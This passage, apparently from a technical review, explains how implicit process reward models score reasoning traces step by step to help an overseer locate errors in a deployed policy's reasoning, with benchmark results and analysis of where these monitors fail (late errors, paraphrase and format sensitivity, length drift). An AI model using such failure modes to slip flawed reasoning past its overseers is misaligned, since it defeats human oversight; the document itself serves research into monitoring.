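Scoring a finished trace means running two models over it, dividing the text into steps, adding up the token scores in each step, and applying a rule that flags either the first bad step or no step. The procedure needs no sampling. Each stage requires a choice, and some choices change which step the rule flags.

### Choosing the two models

The trained model can be the deployed policy or a separate copy trained to score. The policy's own probabilities need no further training, and they come from the model that a person is trying to oversee. A copy can learn from outcome labels, but this training may make it much worse at solving problems. When Yuan and colleagues had their scorers solve 500 MATH problems, the DPO version got 25.8% right and the cross-entropy version 28.6%, compared with 45.2% for the Llama model that both started from. A version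 trained with KTO, another preference-learning method, solved 46.6% but was the worst scorer of the four types they compared. A single model used for both solving and scoring may therefore do each less well than a model trained for that job alone.

A copy can also become outdated as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) avoids this by updating the scorer during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest traces and their outcome labels. The drawback is that scores computed at different times come from different versions of the scorer.

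The reference model is usually the model that training started from. It has to split text into the same tokens as the trained model, and it should not be far too weak or far too strong for the questions. An ideal log-ratio tracks the reference model's own value, which would hardly change from step to step in either case.

During reinforcement learning, the current policy can serve as the reference instead of the fixed starting model. Gao and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates less noisy because the reference model then generates the traces itself. On Qwen3-0.6B, the policy trained this way averaged 16.7% on five mathematics test sets, compared with 15.2% for the one trained with the fixed reference. They didn't test whether updating the reference during training makes it better at finding errors.

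### Running both models over the trace

A language model can process a finished trace in one forward pass (one run through the network), which gives the probabilities at every position, whereas writing a trace takes one pass per token. For each token of the trace, we take the log of the probability each model gave it and subtract. We leave the question's tokens out of the score.

Both models must receive exactly the same text. Jia and colleagues put a blank line between steps for most of the scorers they trained, and read each scorer's output at that point. They did not add one to the implicit PRM's text, because it would change the token probabilities used to compute its scores. They also gave both models identical chat formatting.

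The second model doubles the computation needed for scoring, but not for the whole system. Yuan and colleagues timed best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes several solutions and a scorer picks one. The table shows total computing time, with the generator's time set to 100.

| Generator | Scorer with one model | Log-ratio scorer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 200.9 | 301.6 | 50% |
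| Llama-3.1-8B | 171.1 | 241.7 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 111.1 | 122.2 | 10% |

Scoring looks slow compared with generation by the small models, very likely in part because generation ran on vLLM, which is built for speed, while scoring ran on a general-purpose library. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the scoring pass adds little time. This favors using a small model to score a large policy's traces. Using the large policy's own log-ratios usually requires a reference model of the same size, although the system can save the policy's probabilities during generation and then run only the reference pass. Either way, two passes per trace take far less compute than Monte Carlo estimation.

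### Leaving out the reference model

Yuan and colleagues also tried scoring with the trained model's log-probabilities alone. Their DPO scorer still picked a correct solution about 50% of the time, whether they dropped the reference model only at scoring time or in training as well. Even the untrained Llama model's log-probabilities reached 45.8%, compared with about 39% for picking at random. They argue that a good reference model already gives sound steps a high probability and bad steps a low one, so dividing by its probabilities removes useful information.

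They justify omitting the reference model by treating it as uniform, so that its log-probability is a constant and cancels when two scores are compared. It cancels only if the texts have equal length. With β = 0.05, a uniform model over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens adds roughly 0.6 to the score per token, or 30 for a 50-token step and 18 for a 30-token step. Omitting the reference therefore penalizes longer steps. It also makes every score negative, because the log of a probability is never above zero. A rule that flags the first step with a negative score would then always flag the first step of the trace, so a scorer without a reference needs a threshold other than zero.

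The reference model seems to matter more for locating errors. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B implicit PRMs on ProcessBench with and without the reference model.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, with reference | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| DPO, without | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
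| Cross-entropy, with reference | 67.6 | 46.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Cross-entropy, without | 51.2 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 33.6 | 39.1 |

The DPO averages are almost equal, despite a large loss on the easiest problems and a large gain on the hardest. Some of the loss and gain may come from the decision rule, since Nikulkov used GSM8K to choose the rule and threshold separately for each scorer. Dividing each step's score by the number of tokens in the step is a possible fix for the length penalty, but Nikulkov found that it did not perform well.

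### Cutting the trace and adding up the scores

ProcessBench traces are already divided into steps. For other traces, the simplest method is to cut at line breaks or blank lines, which is reproducible and takes little compute. *StepWiser* (2025) argues that such cuts often separate an explanation from the equation it explains, leaving both incomplete. It instead uses a language model to divide example traces into self-contained steps, then fine-tunes the policy to mark the same kind of divisions as it writes. This gives fewer and more meaningful steps, but it changes the policy, which an overseer may not be free to do.

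Write *c<sub>k</sub>* for the log-ratio score of step *k* and *q<sub>k</sub>* for that of the prefix ending there:

$$c_k = \beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{step } k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}, \qquad q_k = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_k.$$

The scores of single tokens are very noisy, which is a reason to flag whole steps instead. Gao and colleagues cut traces at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and let the policy finish each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The change in score at the new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the branch ended correctly. The score accumulated over the whole prefix did somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.64. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5.) The correlation is weak partly because one sampled ending is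 itself a noisy measure of value.

### Decision rules

Suppose β = 0.05 and a four-step trace has log-ratio sums of +40, +10, −20 and +4. The logistic function σ turns a score of 0 into 0.5.

| Step | Log-ratio sum | Step score *c* | σ(*c*) | Prefix score *q* | σ(*q*) | Change in σ(*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +2.0 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0.88 | +0.38 |
| 2 | +10 | +0.5 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.92 | +0.04 |
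| 3 | −20 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| 4 | +4 | +0.2 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.85 | +0.03 |

**The prefix rule** returns the first step at which σ(*q*) falls below 0.5. Here it flags nothing, because the first two steps raised *q* so much that step 3 doesn't bring it below 0. To trigger the rule, step 3's log-ratio sum would have to be below −50, meaning the trained model would have to give the step less than e<sup>−50</sup> times the reference model's probability. The later an error comes in a trace that began well, the harder it is for this rule to catch.

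**The step rule** applies the same threshold to σ(*c*), so it ignores the surplus and returns step 3. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags any step to which the trained model assigns a lower probability than the reference model does. Only the sign of the log-ratio sum matters at this threshold, so β doesn't affect which step either rule returns once the models are trained. The step rule's weakness is that a single slightly negative step triggers it. If step 2's log-ratio sum were −2 instead of +10, its σ(*c*) would be 0.48 and the rule would return step 2, even though the drop at step 3 is ten times larger.

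**The lowest-step rule** would still return step 3 in that case, because it picks the step with the smallest *c*. Yuan and colleagues use the lowest step score to rate whole solutions, reasoning that a solution is as good as its worst step. The rule has two flaws when used to locate errors. It needs a threshold before it can report that a trace has no error, because every trace has a lowest step. It may also miss the first wrong step and return a worse one that comes later.

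**Drop rules** compare the prefix score before and after a step. A drop in *q* is a negative *c*, so the step with the largest drop in *q* is also the step with the lowest *c*. The step with the largest drop in σ(*q*) can be a different one. For example, a step that takes *q* from 2.5 to 1.5 lowers σ(*q*) by 0.11, while one that takes it from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers σ(*q*) by 0.24. Nikulkov considered both the difference and the ratio of σ(*q*) across a step, as well as the difference in *q*. σ(*q*) isn't an accurate probability of success; if it were, its drop would be a sensible measure of the damage done by a step. When *q* is large, σ(*q*) is so close to 1 that even a serious error barely changes it.

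**The length-normalized prefix rule** divides *q* by the number of tokens so far, so that the sum doesn't grow just because the trace is long. Gao and colleagues use it in IPVRM (implicit prefix-value reward model), their scorer that applies the outcome label to every prefix. If each step in the example has 50 tokens, the average log-ratio per token is 0.80, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.17 after the four steps. The fall is easier to see than in *q*, but dividing by a positive number can't change a sign, so at a threshold of 0.5 this rule always flags the same steps as the prefix rule, and neither flags any in this example. Normalizing can only help with another threshold or in training. Because the averages are small, every σ in the example would be between 0.50 and 0.51 with β = 0.05. IPVRM uses β = 10.

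Gao and colleagues compared the prefix and step rules on ProcessBench, with scorers trained from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Scorer | Average F1, prefix rule | Average F1, step rule |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Implicit PRM (cross-entropy) | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| IPVRM | 32.1 | 39.1 |

The step rule did better than the prefix rule for all three scorers. IPVRM gained the most, even though its training concerns prefixes. The implicit PRM gained the least, and on GSM8K it scored 30.3 under both rules. These results come from one very small model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to larger ones. It makes sense that the step rule did better, though, because the benchmark tests for where an error entered, and the prefix rule's score also depends on how well the trace was going before that step. Every rule also needs a threshold. Jia and colleagues tuned it for two implicit PRMs and chose 0.5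 for one and 0.4 for the other.

### Long traces that backtrack

These methods assume that a trace has clear steps and that the model doesn't correct an error later in the trace. The long traces of reasoning models often meet neither condition. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes them as full of branches, self-corrections and repetition, unlike the tidy answers that follow.

Unclear borders are a problem because where one step ends and the next begins can change what the step rule flags. If the first three steps of the example were merged, their log-ratio sum would be +30 and the rule would miss the error. If step 2 were split into an explanation (+14) and an equation (−4), the rule would flag the equation before reaching step 3.

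*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts traces into pieces of roughly equal token count and makes the pieces longer when there would otherwise be too many. This can split any trace, but the longest traces get the coarsest pieces, where an error is most likely to go unnoticed. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) has a language model cut the trace into pieces that must reproduce the original text exactly when joined in order. This requirement suits log-ratio scores well because it ensures that no part of the trace is skipped, counted twice or reworded. However, the method requires another model call, and the model doing the cutting can make mistakes.

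A harder problem is that the first wrong step may no longer matter if the policy backtracks. It might try *x* = 2, notice a contradiction, withdraw the claim and solve the problem correctly. A detector that flags the withdrawn step has correctly located the first error, but is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the answer. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Early, isolated corrections were often compatible with correct reasoning, while traces with wrong answers more often had serious backtracking that persisted and clustered late. The pattern of corrections may therefore be more informative than the first correction.

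Jia and colleagues propose scoring only the claims that the policy has not withdrawn. After each step, one would draw the argument as a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that follow from it, delete the withdrawn claims, rewrite the rest as ordinary text, and score that text. A rise in the predicted chance of error would point to the latest step. They offer this as a conceptual extension of their scorer, which has an output trained to judge prefixes. The method would be harder to use with log-ratios, because the policy did not write the new text, and the token probabilities would partly reflect the rewriter's choice of words. Each rewritten version would also need its own pair of forward passes, so a 200-step trace would take 400 passes instead of the usual two.

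## How accurately log-ratio scores locate errors

On ProcessBench, log-ratio scorers built from models of up to 8 billion parameters have average F1 scores of about 25 to 46 under the step rule. This is clearly better than chance, since a detector that flags random steps in seven-step traces scores about 15 at most. But even at 46, a reviewer who read only the flagged step would often be reading the wrong step, or a trace with no error in it. Results are better on other tests, mostly because their tasks are easier.

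### Altered facts and best-of-N selection

The earliest evidence is a single example, in which Rafailov and colleagues put a false salary and a false job level into a summary. The correct words after the false salary still got reasonable scores, so the first error did not hide the second. Rafailov and colleagues call this a qualitative observation and say it needs a larger study. The test was also easier than finding errors in practice, because they could compare the faulty summary with a correct version that differed only at the altered words. A reviewer has only the faulty version, so the wrong words must score lower than all the correct ones around them to be identified.

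Yuan and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, using best-of-N selection on 500 MATH problems. They rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step. With 64 candidates per problem, the DPO version raised accuracy from 9.6% to 28.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, from 44.6% to 57.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 63.2% to 72.2% for Llama-3.1-70B. It averaged 50.4% over all settings, compared with 47.8% for an explicit PRM that they trained on step labels from sampled continuations. The log-ratios therefore help distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

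Log-ratio scores that can select correct solutions may still fail to locate the error in a wrong one. Suppose the steps of a correct solution score +0.4, +0.1 and +0.3, while those of another solution to the same problem, which goes wrong at step 2, score −0.2, +0.3 and −0.9. Best-of-N selection picks the correct solution because its lowest score is +0.1 and the other's is −0.9. But in the wrong solution, the step rule flags step 1 and the lowest-step rule flags step 3, so neither finds the error. Selection only requires that some step in the wrong solution score lower than every step in the correct one. It also needs no threshold, and it counts a solution with a false step as a success if the final answer is right.

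In Yuan and colleagues' test, the original Llama model's log-probabilities gave more than half of the DPO scorer's gain over random picking, without any training on outcome labels. Further training on step labels did not raise the average. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the step labels were too noisy or the training method unsuitable. The extra training may instead have helped the scorer locate errors in a way that could not be measured by best-of-N selection.

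### Results on ProcessBench

Gao and colleagues directly tested how well five kinds of scorer locate errors, using four base models. They first fine-tuned each base model on about 230,000 worked solutions, then had it write five solutions to each of many new questions. Whenever the five included both right and wrong answers, they kept one of each to train the scorers.

The table shows F1 averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench. Three of the scorers use log-ratios: DPO, the implicit PRM, and IPVRM, which applies the outcome label to every prefix. Q-RM, which Gao and colleagues class as explicit, scores individual tokens and learns from pairs of answers. The endogenous-reward method takes its scores from the fine-tuned model without reward training.

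| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| Endogenous reward | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Q-RM | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

IPVRM has the highest average with every base model. Its lead over the implicit PRM falls from 13.7 points to 3.4 between the small and large Qwen models but rises from 6.1 to 8.3 between the two Llama models, so it doesn't change consistently with size. Its lead over Q-RM is below one point for three of the four base models. Sampling error in an average over this many traces is also about one point, and variation between training runs adds to it, so those three comparisons are effectively ties.

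The choice of base model matters more than the choice of loss. Moving from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B raises the implicit PRM's score by 16.8 points. Nikulkov's implicit PRMs, built from Llama-3.1-8B, scored about 43 with the reference model, nearly the same as the Qwen3-8B PRM, although the two teams used different models and training data. Scorers built from much larger models may do better still, but two sizes of Qwen are too few to predict by how much.

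With the two smallest base models, the endogenous reward, taken from the fine-tuned model itself, is better at finding errors than DPO and the implicit PRM, which are both trained on outcomes. In best-of-N selection, however, the endogenous reward comes last with all four base models, which is direct evidence that a scorer can be good at one task and poor at the other.

Accuracy also falls on the harder problems. With Qwen3-8B, IPVRM scores 57.2 on GSM8K, 47.8 on MATH, 38.8 on OlympiadBench and 38.6 on Omni-MATH. On MATH it only ties with the implicit PRM and is slightly behind DPO.

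Very different detectors can also have the same F1 score. A detector would score 45.6 if it found the right step in 45.6% of erroneous traces and raised a false alarm on 54.4% of correct ones, but also if it found the right step in only 30.5% of erroneous traces and raised a false alarm on 10% of correct ones. The second would be much less tiring to work with, though its not flagging a trace would be weak evidence that the trace is correct.

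### Training the score on every prefix

IPVRM differs from the implicit PRM mainly in its training loss, which includes a score for every prefix instead of only the finished trace's total. Write *q<sub>t</sub>* for the log-ratio score of the first *t* tokens. The prefix score is its average per token:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{q_t}{t} = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}.$$

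For a trace of *T* tokens with outcome label ℓ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPVRM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\ell\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(\bar v_t + m)\big)\Big],$$

where *m* is a fixed margin. The loss raises every prefix score of a right trace and lowers every prefix score of a wrong one.

Every prefix of a trace can share the trace's outcome label because the rest of the trace is one sampled continuation from that prefix. The label is therefore a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix's value from a single sample. A wrong trace usually begins with correct steps, and the prefixes containing only those steps get the same label as the later ones. Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise can average out over many traces with similar prefixes.

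However, IPVRM's training target is still value. The earlier multiplication trace ended in the right answer, so IPVRM's loss would raise the score of the prefix ending in the false claim "four 25s make 110". Gao and colleagues accept such labels to get a training signal at every token.

Because the margin is set to 5, the loss becomes small only when a prefix of a right trace scores above +5 or a prefix of a wrong trace scores below −5. With IPVRM's β of 10, a score of +5 means an average log-ratio of 0.5 per token, so the trained model would have to give a 200-token trace e<sup>100</sup> times the probability that the reference model does. As with the implicit PRM, training may push the scores of some traces it has seen that far, but new traces will almost never come close. Gao and colleagues therefore use σ(*v̄<sub>t</sub>*) as a score for separating good prefixes from bad ones, and don't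 claim that it is a calibrated probability.

The margin accounts for only a small part of the improvement. With Qwen3-0.6B, removing it lowered average F1 from 39.1 to 37.0, and doubling it to 10 changed nothing. The implicit PRM scored 25.4, so most of the gain must come from labelling every prefix, length normalization, or both.

Besides keeping long and short prefixes on a similar scale, length normalization affects which tokens the loss pushes hardest. A token contributes to the score of every prefix that contains it, with a weight of β/*t* in each. Early tokens are in more prefixes, including the short ones where each token counts for more. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, the push on token *i* is almost exactly proportional to

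$$\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}.$$

In a 500-token trace, IPVRM's loss gives token 50 about 20 times as strong a training signal as token 450, while the implicit PRM's loss gives every token the same signal. IPVRM may therefore learn less about late steps than early ones. Breaking down its ProcessBench results by error position could test this.

Gao and colleagues changed the balance by weighting the prefixes. One variant gives prefix *t* a weight proportional to 1 − *t*/*T*, which favors early prefixes, and another uses *t*/*T*, which favors late ones. The table shows each variant's average F1 on ProcessBench and best-of-N accuracy on MATH.

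| Prefixes favored | F1, Qwen3-0.6B | F1, Llama-3.2-1B | Best-of-N, Qwen3-0.6B | Best-of-N, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 37.2 | 32.4 | 46.5 | 15.3 |
| None | 39.1 | 34.0 | 45.2 | 14.3 |
| Early | 40.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 14.2 |

With both base models, the variants rank in opposite orders on best-of-N selection and error location. Anyone who chose a scorer by its best-of-N accuracy would have picked the variant that was worst at locating errors. The differences are only a few points, but their direction makes sense, because a detector has to identify the first error when it occurs, while a good choice between finished answers depends more on how each one ended up.

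These F1 scores are all for whole steps. The evidence for single tokens is much weaker. In the branching experiment described earlier, the correlation was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero even with 2,500 branches.

This was a hard test, though, because each branch had only one sampled ending. The policy solves about a third of these problems, so a single outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.47. If token choice typically changed the chance of success by 0.05, even a perfect measure of that change would correlate with the outcome at only about 0.1. IPVRM's result is well below that, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a weak signal from none. Sampling more endings per branch would make the result clearer.

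The score of the whole prefix did better, with an AUC of 0.64, but this result is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues' formula uses the absolute value of the score, which discards its sign. They also pooled branches from different questions, so some of the 0.64 may come from differences between questions, which don't help find the wrong step within one trace.

### A test in translation

Most work on step scores uses mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on translation between English and German, Chinese or Russian. At a given point in a translation, they took the translating model's two most probable next tokens. They generated three complete translations from each, rated these with an automatic quality metric, and counted the token with the higher average rating as better. The test set has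 1,200 such pairs, and a scorer is right when it gives the better token the higher log-ratio.

A model with 3 billion parameters, trained with DPO on ordinary pairs of translations, was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Feng and colleagues trained it on pairs that share a prefix and split at one token, accuracy rose to 66.0%. The improvement was similar with KTO, from 56.2% to 64.4%.

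The form of the DPO loss helps explain the improvement. If two translations begin with the same tokens, the scores of those tokens cancel, so the loss acts only on the tokens after the split. Ordinary pairs usually differ from near the start, which leaves many more ways to divide the difference among the tokens. However, producing pairs with a shared beginning takes several full translations for every token position.

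The same 1,200 pairs can also be used to compare ranking with localization. The model trained on shared-prefix pairs picked the better translation 86.3% of the time when it compared complete translations, but 66.0% of the time when it compared only the tokens where they diverged. Most of what it had learned about quality therefore showed up in the scores of tokens after the point of divergence.

Three sampled translations per token give a noisy label, which probably lowers the measured accuracy somewhat. But the scorer is given the position that matters in this test, while a detector for real translations would have to find it.

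### Sensitivity to wording

Several teams, including Lin and colleagues (2024), have reported that log-ratio scorers tend to rank new answers less accurately than explicit reward models do, especially when the answers differ from the training data. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because log-ratio scorers depend too heavily on wording. A log-ratio is computed from particular tokens, and the same idea can be expressed in many different tokens.

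The two kinds of scorer are closely comparable because both can start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's hidden representation of the answer, a long list of numbers that encodes much of the answer's meaning, while a log-ratio scorer uses token probabilities.

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training update changes the score of an answer that is not in the training data. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the output layer changes. Write *h* for the representation of the new answer, and *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> for those of the preferred and rejected answers in the training pair. The explicit model's score changes in proportion to

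$$\langle h,\; h^{+} - h^{-}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, a measure of similarity. A new answer that resembles the preferred one in meaning gets a higher score, whatever words it uses.

For the log-ratio scorer, the change is a sum over all pairs of one token from the new answer and one from a training answer. Each term is the similarity of the two tokens' contexts multiplied by a coefficient. For token *a* in the new answer and token *b* in the preferred answer, the coefficient is

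$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a\mid\text{context of }b) - \pi(b\mid\text{context of }a) + \sum_{v}\pi(v\mid\text{context of }a)\,\pi(v\mid\text{context of }b),$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose that in both contexts the model gives probability 0.5 to "so" and 0.5 to "therefore". If the new answer and the preferred answer both use "therefore", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5. If the new answer uses "so", it is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Rewarding "therefore" thus lowers the score of "so", although the two words mean the same here. The two tokens compete for the same probability, so one can only gain at the other's expense.

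In a simplified case where every answer is a single token, the update changes the output weights of only the preferred and rejected tokens. All other tokens' scores shift by the same amount, because the probabilities must still sum to one. The scorer therefore can't rank two tokens that were absent from its training data, so its accuracy on them is exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if their hidden representations are well organized.

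Real answers are longer and real training changes the hidden representations, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they trained scorers to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed, using four handwritten replies of each kind. The explicit models and the log-ratio scorers both ranked these replies perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of the replies, the explicit models still had 100% accuracy, while the log-ratio scorers had about 2%. Guessing would give 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases' log-ratio scores in the wrong direction, as the negative coefficients predict.

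That experiment used very few replies, which makes a scorer more likely to memorize them. Razin and colleagues then used ordinary datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of scorer ranked the better answer higher.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
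| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics test set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most worrying for error localization because a log-ratio scorer that was almost perfect on its own kind of mathematical solution was close to guessing on solutions from another source. After training on general chat, however, log-ratio scorers were ten points better than explicit models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

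These experiments rank complete answers, so they are only indirect evidence about single steps. If the same mechanism applies, a valid step could get a low score because its wording is unusual, and a false step could get a high score because it uses phrases typical of successful solutions. A simple test would be to paraphrase the steps of ProcessBench traces without changing the mathematics, then count how often the flagged step changes.

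Razin and colleagues also show that a log-ratio scorer can learn to recognize right answers without learning to write them. They trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly but could not produce one valid cycle. This is possible because a log-ratio measures relative change. If training raises the probability of a right answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the answer gets a high score, although the model will still almost never write it. This matters if a small model is to check a larger one, because it may have to check solutions that it couldn't have produced.

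### Unfamiliar formats and unstable scores

Gao and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that the implicit PRM had learned features of its training format that did not carry over to ProcessBench. The solutions used to train their scorers mark each action with a tag such as ASSESS, ADVANCE or VERIFY, while ProcessBench solutions have a different, fixed layout. The candidates in their best-of-N test came from the same fine-tuned policy as the training data, so they shared its format. With Qwen3-8B, the implicit PRM and IPVRM scored almost the same on that test, at 46.7% and 46.8%, but IPVRM led by 3.4 points on ProcessBench.

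This is plausible, especially given Razin and colleagues' results, but ProcessBench both has an unfamiliar format and requires the scorer to find a step instead of choosing an answer. Either difference could explain why the scorers perform differently. Rewriting the same traces in both formats would isolate the effect of format. This matters for oversight because an overseer could train a scorer on the deployed policy's own traces. If format causes many of the errors, ProcessBench results would understate how well such a scorer would do.

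The training run is another source of error. *Se-DPO* found a 56% overlap between the highest-scoring tokens early and late in training, compared with 20% expected by chance. It used 200 examples and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on chat preferences. The rankings steadily approached the final one during training, but this is little evidence that the final ranking is right, because the scores had to match it by the last checkpoint either way. Training two scorers with different random seeds and comparing the steps they flag would test stability better.

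The same study found that scores varied most between checkpoints at tokens where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between this uncertainty and the variance of the score. In a reasoning trace, these tokens probably include the points where the policy chooses between approaches, which are also points where an argument can easily go wrong.

Adding up the scores in a step reduces this problem only in some cases. *Se-DPO* found that the noise in neighboring tokens' scores was almost uncorrelated. If each token in a 50-token step has independent noise of size *s*, the noise in the sum is √50 × *s*, or about 7*s*. An error that slightly lowers the scores of many tokens can stand out, because the drops add up faster than the noise. But if the error is one wrong digit and lowers only that token's score, the drop must be well above 7*s* for the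 step score to show it reliably.

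## Reading value from the deployed policy itself

Nearly all the scores above come from a separate copy that researchers trained to score, but an overseer needs to check the deployed policy. The copy can't simply replace the policy because training a model to score can make it much worse at solving problems, as Yuan and colleagues found. The overseer also can't tell from the copy's scores which step the policy's own probabilities would have flagged.

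Reading value estimates directly from the policy would avoid both problems. Researchers have tried to do this by comparing the policy with its starting model, inverting its logits, training one unused token to represent a verdict, and attaching small probes to its hidden states.

### The policy's log-ratio to its starting model

The simplest method keeps the log-ratio formula but puts the reinforcement-trained policy in the numerator and the model it started from in the denominator. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computed this score for 32 traces that the policy Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B wrote for one AIME 2024 problem. The running total rose with the number of tokens in every trace, and longer traces tended to end with higher totals. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than right ones, so ranking traces by their totals would tend to favor wrong answers.

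A single problem is a small sample, but the mathematics predicts that the total log-ratio will rise. On text that the policy writes, the average log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The total therefore drifts upward on average, whether or not the reasoning is sound. At the exact optimum for a small β, the total for a right trace could not exceed the log of one over the reference model's success rate. If the reference model solved the problem one time in 100, every right trace would total about 4.6, whether it had 200 tokens or 20,000. A total that keeps growing with length suggests that training did not reach that optimum. Training may not even have aimed for it, since many runs drop the KL penalty, including those of Yang and colleagues. Any change of style or format then adds to the log-ratio without reflecting value.

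The upward drift also weakens the step rule, which flags a step when its log-ratio sum is negative. Drift adds more to the sum in longer steps, so an error there must cause a larger drop to bring the sum below zero. One possible remedy is to subtract the policy's average log-ratio at each position, which can be computed exactly from the two models' next-token distributions. This would remove the average drift but not the noise from changes of style.

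*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used the log-ratio to guide a search on MATH problems, choosing among four continuations from the policy at each paragraph break. Averaged over three models, the search solved 63.5% of problems, while choosing at random solved 66.1%. Neither experiment tested whether the log-ratio drops at a false step, but both give little reason to expect that it does. Log-ratios have worked better when trained with a loss to separate correct traces from incorrect ones.

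### Endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, do without a reference model. They argue that ordinary training on text already gives a model a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward. A language model computes a logit *f*(*s*, *a*) for every possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{f(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

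The constant α is a temperature. In reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, the optimal policy has the same form, with soft action values *Q* in place of the logits. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the *Q* that best explains examples of expert behavior. One version maximizes the likelihood of the examples, as next-token training does, so the trained logits solve both problems.

The Bellman equation says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. Solving it for the reward gives

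$$r(s_t,a_t) = f(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where *V*(*s*) is α times the log of the sum in the denominator above. Over a whole answer the values cancel, leaving α times the answer's log-probability plus a constant for the question. This total tends to fall with length, the opposite bias to the policy's log-ratio.

A more serious flaw is that the step scores can change when the policy doesn't. Adding the same number to every logit at one prefix changes *V* there without changing any token probabilities. Suppose α is 1, two steps have log-probabilities of −2 and −3, and *V* is 10 at the question, 8 after the first step and 11 after the second. The steps score 0 and −6, so the second looks wrong. If we add 5 to every logit at the prefix between them, the scores become −5 and −1, and the first looks wrong instead. The training text is equally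 likely in both cases, so its likelihood can't show which scores are right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of the expert's policy would not determine the true reward, and their accuracy guarantee covers only comparisons between two complete answers. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) avoids the problem by dropping the value terms and using log-probabilities relative to a baseline.

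The reward also may not measure whether reasoning is correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the proof assumes near-optimal expert demonstrations. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and concludes that the reward describes the logical consistency of the training data. However, the proof does not involve logic and would work equally well for text full of fallacies. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a "triviality bias" in the simpler reward that uses log-probability alone. The most predictable token in any context scores highest under this reward, so an unusual but valid step would score lower than a familiar phrase.

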